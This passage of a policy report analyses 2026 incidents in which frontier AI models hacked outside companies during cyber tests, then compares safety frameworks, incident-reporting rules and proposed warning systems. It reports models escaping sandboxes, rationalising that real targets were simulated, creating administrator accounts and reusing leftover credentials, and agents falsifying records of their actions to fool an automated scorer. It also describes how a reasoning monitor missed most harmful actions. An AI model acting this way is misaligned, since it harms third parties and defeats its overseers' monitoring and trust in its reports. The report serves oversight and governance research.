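The fourth incident was the earliest. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic missed those transcripts in its first search, and staff found them in August while gathering records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

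Meta and Google have published much less. On 5 August Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw at another company, in a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and didn't name the affected company. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague". Meta promised Fortune (2026) a full retrospective. Google confirmed in September, about four months afterwards, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026).

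### Did the models know that the targets were real?

In all four of its cases, Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that the setting was a simulation with no internet access. In July the company therefore described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Six weeks later it withdrew that judgement, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

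The strongest evidence is about Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Researchers later restarted the model from various points in the transcript and made it clearer that the setting was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed fresh copies of the model the same computer outputs without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system.

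Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also found recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Opus 4.7 showed this recklessness more plainly, since it recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The internal model did better by deciding to stop, but that may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

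Anthropic could not find a single cause, but it did find that it had probably made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out some deliberately impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Staff had suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees preferred the version trained without them. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. In contrast, Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from OpenAI's agents contained some falsified records of the agents' actions, all on a small scale. In the reasoning they read, the deception was directed at the automated scorer, not people. That is only partly reassuring, because human investigators rely on the same records.

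### How warning, assessment and containment performed

OpenAI had warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time it either continued the tests or soon resumed them. It detected the warning signs adequately but judged them poorly. Anthropic had no warning, because it generally checked only a sample of test transcripts after the tests.

OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, when Anthropic tried a similar monitor of its own on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor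 flagged about 50%.

**Security assessment.** The tests measured whether a model could hack, but nobody had properly assessed whether it might hack a third party in the process. Anthropic's audits before release did not detect misalignment this severe. The company had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's boundaries. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Developers should probably have run a similar test earlier, since giving a hacking test a broken target is an ordinary mistake.

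**Containment.** Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had more layers, but its agents got through them by combining previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face's security team, PyPI's automatic defences and, in one case, the model itself stopped intrusions into outside organisations while they were happening, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did.

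On the day OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face incident, it told the company. Anthropic began notifying the three organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents, and was still trying to reach one on 30 July. The two it had reached hadn't noticed anything and might never have known if Anthropic had not reviewed its records. Hugging Face's blog post was in that sense the most effective warning of the summer, because it led to OpenAI's disclosure and then to Anthropic's review.

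### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model by 25 July and locked away its weights. It is also building a tool that can halt every test of a given type across the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in outside cyber tests and a new monitoring program. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the program blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person.

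Anthropic's new rules for outside testers address the causes of these particular accidents. Before a test, the partner has to verify the isolation, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. Under the rules, prompts should also give an order, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming "You do not have internet access". If the model turns out to have access, the order still applies, whereas the false claim would give the model a reason to doubt everything around it.

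Outsiders can check only some of this. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and their remit excluded the company's handling of the incident. They therefore couldn't judge arguably the most important decision, made on 27 June, to let the test continue. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

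### Rules that start at release

In these incidents, testing before release caused the harm, but rules with their main checkpoint just before release are based on the reasonable assumption that an unreleased model hasn't harmed anyone yet. Models are least restrained during hacking tests, which developers run because they don't yet know what the models can do. Requiring more testing before release would create more opportunities for such accidents unless the rules also covered the test environment.

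OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model that did most of the hacking, so a regulator who waited for a release would never have examined it. The victims also weren't users of the model. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to any terms of use for it and had no way to know that a test was under way.

The same problem underlies a dispute in Europe. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this puts the tests beyond the Act's reach. Their argument is strongest for OpenAI's internal research model and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when copies of it joined the attack. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though legislators presumably had planned trials in mind, not escapes. And Article 55's duty to assess the risks from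 development would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

Even if the lawyers are right about the tests, the Commission could ask what the incidents reveal about the security of the models these companies do sell.

### What the authorities have done

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. An investigation would probably force the Commission to take a position on the research exemption.

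The two companies in Bloomberg's report also published the most about their incidents. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records, and the victims it reached had not known about them. If investigators pursue companies that disclose incidents in detail but not those that issue a short statement, the next developer to find something in its logs will have a reason not to disclose it. The Commission could reduce this problem by asking Meta and Google the same questions.

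In the United States, the response has mostly been letters and bills. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for tests of frontier models. These are the right three subjects, but a senator's letter can't compel a company to act.

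### Plans for a loss-of-control emergency

Exactly a year before Anthropic's first disclosure, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study of how governments and developers should prepare for an AI system that escapes human control. It divides the work into detection, escalation and containment. It is debatable whether the summer's events count as loss of control. OpenAI ended the runs soon after it understood what was happening, so its staff had lost track of the agents more than they had lost the ability to stop them, though the same weaknesses would matter in a worse case.

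Somani and colleagues warned that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent validation, and that governments and developers had no agreed list of warning signs. They recommended shared criteria and better exchange of information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning levels that ends at level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. It argues that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually. OpenAI's case fits this pattern, since the agents went from a single note in May to a coordinated attack in July. A shared list that included "isolated agents are exchanging messages" would have given the team that noticed this in May a reason to alert others.

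The RAND study found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. On 27 June, responders had the facts but no rule for deciding whether they amounted to an emergency. Some proposed definitions wouldn't have helped. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), for example, generally reserves "emergency" for catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, and nothing in June looked like one. OpenAI is now writing triggers based on behaviour, such as attempts to get round a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which had occurred by the end of May.

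OpenAI has also promised to specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. That should help close the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in public documents. Somani and colleagues say developers should also practise their escalation procedures regularly. A drill might have exposed the disconnect between the on-call staff and the leaders who didn't know about the message board.

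Somani and colleagues cautioned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. OpenAI's agents had administrator-level access at Hugging Face by 12 July, a week before the alert that led OpenAI to the agents. The danger could also continue after a run ended. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found credentials that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. The clean-up included removing 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

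Staff also needed several attempts to switch everything off. By 23 July, they had reported that all work with the family of internal research models was shut down. They then found one more version, which had been receiving little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. An emergency plan therefore needs an up-to-date list of every running copy of a model.

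## What the frameworks have in common and where they differ

On paper, governments and companies have settled on much the same duties for developers of frontier AI. CSIS compared six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. It found four duties in all nine texts: write a safety framework, publish at least a summary of it, assess a model's risks and take steps to reduce them. Many of the texts, but not all, cover incident reporting. None of the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes the shutdown requirement of California's vetoed SB 1047.

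This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the texts draw on the same earlier policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of its rewritten policy, says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. California, New York and the EU then began to require such documents. If the early company policies neglected something, the laws modelled on them could easily neglect it too.

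### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Early warning | Security assessment | Emergency response | Controllability | Legal force | Trigger | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's framework 3.0 | Calls for monitoring and warning systems | Grades each use by scenario, intelligence and scale | Calls for a response system | Appendix on controlling agents | Guidance | Risk level of the use | Nobody directly |
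| TC260's emergency guide and China's filing rules | Live monitoring with automatic alerts | Content tests before public release | Four incident levels; immediate reports from Level 3 up | Suspending the service | Guide voluntary, filing compulsory | An incident; a public release | The CAC, for filing |
| NIST's framework | Monitoring in use | Tests against the organisation's own limits | Plans for response and recovery | A person responsible for switching off | Voluntary | The organisation's choice | Nobody |
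| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Light tests at set points in development | Full assessment of four named risks | First report in 2 to 15 days | No proceeding while risk is unacceptable | Act binding, Code voluntary | 10^25 training operations, or designation | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Summaries of risk from internal use (California) | Published framework and results | Report in 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | No shutdown power | Binding, in New York from January 2027 | 10^26 operations, plus high revenue for the heavier duties | Each state's Attorney General |
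| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Searches of development logs | Risk reports every three to six months | Covered in a separate compliance document | Promises to delay in two situations | Voluntary | "Highly capable" models, for the strictest promises | Chief executive and one other official |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High and Critical thresholds | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Separate incident plan | Halt at Critical until safeguards are specified | Voluntary | Reaching a threshold | Chief executive; the board can reverse him |
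| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Alert thresholds below each critical level | Safety case before general release | Little detail | Extra checks on models that might undermine control | Voluntary | Reaching an alert threshold or critical level | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | Yellow lines | Joint judgement of setting, threat source and capability | Suspending the release of an open model | Restricting development past a red line | Voluntary | A yellow or red line | Nobody |

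Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) "our voluntary framework" and can rewrite it at will. California can fine large developers for breaking the frameworks they publish under SB 53, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to satisfy that law. Each company therefore has one document that the state can enforce and another that it probably can't, and largely decides which promises go in each.

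What brings a model under a framework matters as much as the duties the framework imposes. A small, mediocre model that sets drug doses in a hospital would rate as high risk under TC260's scheme but fall outside the European and American rules in the table. A very powerful model that its developer uses only internally is covered by the company's own thresholds and California's confidential summaries but doesn't need a Chinese filing.

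### One break-out under every set of rules

Suppose the developer of Heron is testing a successor, Heron 2, in a sandbox. On Monday at 9 a.m. the model finds an internet connection left open. It logs in to an accounting firm's server with a password it found online and reads the firm's price lists. It deletes nothing and nobody is hurt. The files contain no personal data, so privacy law does not apply. Staff discover the intrusion on Tuesday at 9 a.m.

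In this hypothetical case, training took 2 × 10^26 operations and New York's law is already in force. The developer earns more than $500 million a year, has signed the EU's Code, and has adopted each voluntary framework in turn.

| Framework | Does it count? | Who must be told? | By when? | Who can order a shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's framework 3.0 | Yes, as a risk it describes | Nobody | No deadline | The developer |
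| TC260's emergency guide | Probably not, because Heron 2 isn't a public service yet | The regulator, if it does count | Immediately at Level 3 or above | The developer |
| NIST's framework | If the developer's own plan says so | The people affected | No deadline | Whoever the developer has made responsible |
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office | Sunday, 9 a.m. | The developer; the Commission might later request restrictions |
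| SB 53 | No | Nobody | No deadline | The developer |
| RAISE Act | No | Nobody | No deadline | The developer |
| Anthropic's policy | Yes, as evidence about misalignment | Readers of a later risk report | Possibly months later | The chief executive and one other official; software can also end the run |
| OpenAI's framework and incident plan | Yes, as a breach of a security boundary | Internal response teams; authorities if a law requires it | Teams at once; authorities by the legal deadline | The response teams, after 30 minutes without proof of a false alarm |
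| Google DeepMind's framework | As a reason to revise the risk assessment | Authorities, if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated public danger | No deadline | The unnamed "governance function" |
| Shanghai framework | As evidence about which zone Heron 2 is in | Nobody | No deadline | The developer |

Only the EU's rules would probably get a report to a government within the week, and that depends on how the dispute over the Act's research exemption ends.

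Small changes to the facts would change the answers considerably. If the model's escape had injured one of the accounting firm's employees, New York would require a report by Friday, and California by the Wednesday 15 days after the discovery. The European deadline would still be Sunday, because the Code gives companies less time to report a cyber breach than an injury. If Heron 2 had forged its logs to mislead its developer, both states might count the incident, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If training had taken half as many operations, the model would be exactly at the American threshold without exceeding it, so neither state would count even the injury.

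The European and Californian deadlines also start only when the developer knows of or suspects an incident. Anthropic's earliest intrusion happened in January 2026, but its staff didn't find it until August, so a five-day deadline would have started about seven months after the intrusion. A developer can avoid starting the deadline by never searching its logs. Neither law requires developers to search the records of test runs at fixed intervals, although compliance would be easy to check.

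The accounting firm needs to know most urgently because it has to change its passwords, but every fixed deadline in the table is for telling an authority or the developer's own staff. The firm would have to rely on the developer's goodwill or on NIST's advice to inform the people affected, which sets no deadline.

### What the company policies leave out

The most detailed scoring of company policies comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses the twelve policies that companies had published after the Seoul summit. It gives each company a mark from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored the policies and two others checked the scores.

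Each company's overall score is the average of four equally weighted parts, and the criteria within each part have different weights. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the average of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four parts. OpenAI got 33%. Cohere, a Canadian company that mainly sells to businesses, came last with 8%.

| Part | Median | Best company | Best promises combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
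| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The most useful column is the last, which scores an imaginary policy combining the best provision that any of the twelve companies has published on each criterion. (The study's summary gives an overall figure of 51% because it uses a lower number for risk analysis.) A company at the median could triple its score by copying promises its rivals have already made. Those promises would be hard to dismiss as impractical, particularly in governance, where the gap is widest.

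The low scores partly reflect the standards used. Nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA wrote their policies mainly about risks in particular fields of use, so they were bound to score poorly on a test focused on catastrophe.

Some gaps are harder to excuse. No company scored above 10% on having a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. Seven had nothing on internal audit. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as important as a pause.

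*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford memo, compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general risk-management standards, chiefly ISO 31000 and its companion for AI, but gives no scores. The comparison helps explain why an undefined limit on risk is a problem. In the standards, the size of a risk depends on the severity and likelihood of harm, whereas a company threshold usually describes something a model can do.

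Two thresholds, such as "helps a novice make a known pathogen" and "automates an attack on a well-defended company", may both be labelled "High", but the label includes no estimate of how many people would attempt either or how much damage they would do. A company can't tell from the labels which danger deserves more of its safety budget, and a regulator can't tell whether the thresholds are equally strict.

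The comparison also showed weaknesses in the standards. ISO 31000 and its AI companion don't explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, as some company policies do, and they rarely mention stress tests by outsiders. They may also be slow to reflect new practices, because ISO reviews its standards every five years and the first company framework for frontier AI was only three years old in September 2026. A developer could follow the general standards fully and still have no plan for what to do after Heron 2 got out. A future standard could combine ISO's approach to justifying thresholds with the companies' channels for reporting incidents, which is roughly what Ziosi and colleagues recommend.

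### Grades for nine companies

SaferAI graded only documents. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers what companies have done, including their tests, research and treatment of whistleblowers. The summer edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected the evidence, and seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew. The experts could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The final score is the average of their grades, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

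| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The winter figures come from the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). OpenAI lost 0.03 points, which lowered its letter grade, but a change that small could easily be noise when a handful of people mark each area and one of them is new. xAI's score fell too far to dismiss as noise. The company also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition.

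The reviewers gave their lowest marks for existential safety, meaning plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The best grade was a D+. They also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. "Weakened" describes OpenAI more accurately, because it still promises to halt at its Critical level.

The grades use evidence up to 3 June 2026, five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they reflect what an informed outsider could have known just before the break-outs. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in both SaferAI's scoring and the index, and both had serious incidents that summer. The same two companies also published the most about what went wrong, and others may have found or disclosed less, so the incidents don't show that good scores are worthless. But a customer would have been wrong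 to take a C+ as a sign that a company's test environments were secure.

### Which countries could respond

The November 2026 study by the World Internet Conference assessed governments and their wider institutions rather than individual companies. Researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, such as whether the country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the answers under 22 indicators and placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. A country in either of the top two tiers has "relatively stable arrangements" for that indicator.

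| Arrangement | Share of countries in the top two tiers | Number out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds | About 16 |
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds | About 16 |
| Responding to incidents, recovering and learning from them | About 40% | About 10 |
| Warning other countries and holding joint exercises | Under 30% | At most 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter | About 6 |
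| Controlling deployment and permissions | About a fifth | About 5 |

More countries can detect a danger than can respond to it. OpenAI had the same imbalance in June, when its staff saw the agents' activity and let the test continue.

The rules behind the tiers make some of these figures too high and others too low. To reach the second-highest tier for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and evidence that officials have handled a specific AI incident since 2024. It doesn't need any rule on near misses, even though the indicator's name includes "near-miss sharing". Officials would therefore probably hear about Heron 2's harmless trip routinely in fewer than six countries.

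The study leaves out general cybersecurity rules that don't mention AI. A country with an excellent system for reporting hacks could therefore score badly, even though its cyber agency would probably cope well with hacking by an AI agent. The study also treats a lack of public evidence as a "no", which penalises secretive governments more than unprepared ones. It sensibly does not combine the indicators into a national ranking.

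### What scoring a document can show

Scoring a company's document provides good evidence of what the company has promised. It can reveal that a promise is missing or has become vaguer since the last version, and a rival's stronger promise shows that a better one is feasible. Anyone who disagrees with one of SaferAI's 780 scores can look up the quotation and reasoning behind it.

A framework's score is poor evidence of how well its promises would work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can earn marks for defining a threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch anything. A score also doesn't show whether the company keeps its promises. According to their study, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually share them. A company with excellent private practices and a thin public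 policy would lose marks unfairly. An auditor would need inside access to tell these cases apart, and Bengio and colleagues note that there are no standardised external audits of companies' compliance with their frameworks.

Rankings also depend on what the scorer counts. In SaferAI's study, Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's policy describes threats and monitoring more explicitly. AI Lab Watch, a website that also considered other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The order among the leaders is also out of date, since SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3 dropped the commitment to pause and added public risk reports, so it could score higher or lower.

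The four studies share people and evidence, so their agreement that thresholds are vague counts for less than four independent findings would. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, though its own reviewers did the grading. SaferAI staff helped write the Oxford memo, and two of them are listed as contributors to the World Internet Conference study. Zeng Yi, who co-led that study, is also one of the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the company from the United Arab Emirates that came third in SaferAI's scoring, and SaferAI discloses this. Few people do this work, so the overlap doesn't suggest bad faith.

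### Who would notice a pattern?

The testing contractor Irregular was involved in the intrusions by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. Each company could see its own logs, and nobody had the job of comparing them.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, likens this to banking before the 2008 financial crisis, when supervisors examined banks one at a time and paid too little attention to risks that many banks shared. He proposes a two-layer warning system for the AI that developers use internally. He notes that purely internal tools are still largely outside any formal regime, although California's confidential summaries now cover some of the risk.

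**The first layer** passes on warnings. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators send reports in a fixed format to a government coordinator. The coordinator sorts the reports by severity and forwards each to one of four standing groups of defenders, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group has agreed beforehand what to do, such as isolating a network or revoking access. The coordinator also checks whether the same problem has appeared at more than one company.

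In the Heron 2 case, the developer would file a report on Tuesday. The coordinator might recall that another developer had reported an open connection at the same testing contractor a month earlier. By Wednesday, all of the contractor's customers could be checking their own connections.

**The second layer** decides how much protection a model needs, much as banking rules require more capital for riskier loans. It uses three measures:

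- *Effective compute-at-risk* estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the model's effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *Cumulative red-team hours* counts the time experts have spent attacking the model. An hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has deep access.
- *An alignment robustness score* records how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

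A bad result on these measures would lead to more audits, tighter limits on tools or a slower release. Requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities advanced unusually fast, and relax when progress slowed.

The second measure gives companies an incentive to grant independent testers full access. Suppose a company's own staff spend 1,000 hours attacking Heron 2 with full access. If their independence is weighted at 0.3, they contribute 300 weighted hours. Independent testers spend 400 hours but have only an ordinary customer's access, which Mehta provisionally weights at 0.2, so they contribute 80. With full access, they would contribute 400, raising the total from 380 to 700 with no additional testing hours.

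The first measure would have scored sandboxed models too low in the summer of 2026. Suppose Heron 2 has an effective compute of 2 × 10^26 and an autonomy of 0.8. Once it is on sale, with a reach of 0.5, it scores 8 × 10^25. In a sealed sandbox its reach is zero, so its score is also zero, yet the break-outs began in sandboxes that staff believed were sealed. Mehta anticipates this problem and sets a minimum reach for very capable models. With a minimum of 0.01, Heron 2 would score 1.6 × 10^24 in the sandbox, or 2% of its score on sale, which is still far too low for a model that has been assigned hacking tasks.

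Mehta is unusually frank about the drawbacks of his own proposal. Companies would try to improve the numbers without reducing the danger, as banks have done with their risk calculations. Current international banking rules limit how much banks can gain this way by not letting a bank's own models put its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. He wants standard tables to serve a similar purpose for AI. Heavy paperwork could also favour large companies, so he would apply the strictest rules only to companies whose failure would affect the whole sector.

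A more serious danger is that the coordinator might misuse its position. A government that receives reports on every leading model's most dangerous abilities could use them for spying, or punish a company it dislikes. The reports would also attract foreign intelligence services. Mehta's proposed safeguards include legal limits on how officials can use the data, keeping model weights out of the reports, and clauses that end the scheme unless legislators renew it. These safeguards would help in a country with strong courts, but he accepts that they don't remove the risk.

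The banking comparison has important limits. Nobody can audit a model's "capability" the way accountants can check a balance sheet. A central bank can lend money to a bank whose safety margins fail, but no institution could do anything equivalent about a model that has escaped. Mehta concedes that his measures might give false assurance, and he hasn't tested them yet.

The first layer looks worth trying soon because it needs little more than a report form, a staffed office and people willing to answer the phone. The office could still be a problem in the United States. Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and that NIST's testing centre handle the technical work, but neither has a mandate to make companies report. The second layer should wait until exercises show that its numbers correspond to real danger.

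### A common form and a crisis mechanism

Warnings shared between countries need a format that officials in each country can understand. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. According to the World Internet Conference, the framework proposes compatible items of information that each country can adapt to its own rules. The conference itself suggests shared fields, including a description of the incident, the systems involved, and the type and severity of the harm.

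A first incident report covers seven items under the EU's Code and four under California's rules. With a shared core of items, a developer's staff could fill in most of a report once and send it to both the EU and California within hours.

This proposal is the easiest to carry out, but it would also achieve the least. Adopting a common form wouldn't require anyone to submit it, and the American state laws wouldn't require anyone to submit one about Heron 2. If each country adapts the form freely, the versions may become too different to compare. Governments may also agree only on the fields that embarrass nobody and leave out the cause, which other developers most need to know.

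The OECD already runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but the monitor relies on media reports. It presumably couldn't have included Anthropic's January intrusion before the company disclosed it in September. A rise in recorded incidents may also partly reflect journalists' growing interest in AI.

China has promoted a more ambitious idea. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body whose purposes include beneficial, safe and fair AI. The Chair's Statement from the accompanying conference called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the three items in Xi Jinping's 2025 speech, and for "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms". The statement sets out intentions but doesn't specify who would contact whom, about what, or how quickly.

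The World Internet Conference's study supplies some of the missing detail. It recommends specialist contact points in each country, agreed criteria for escalating an incident, response deadlines and joint exercises. Its model for the exercises is Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization had several countries rehearse a major disease outbreak. Such an exercise takes some staff time and travel, and it could quickly reveal that nobody answers the phone at a contact point.

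The larger drawback is political. A country that reports a dangerous model also reveals what its developers can build and how they failed to contain it, and a rival could use both. Governments will therefore be tempted to report late or to report only what has already leaked. A new organisation could also duplicate the work of the OECD and the existing network of national testing institutes, or compete with them for influence. If developers in different countries had to choose between two incompatible reporting systems, warnings would spread more slowly than they do now.

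A mechanism could begin by sharing the few facts that help the recipient and reveal little about the sender. If Heron 2 had entered a server in Singapore, officials there would need to know the server's address, the time of the intrusion and which password to cancel, but not the model's test scores. The "incident line" that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could carry a message that short, if the two governments also agree on which incidents justify using it.
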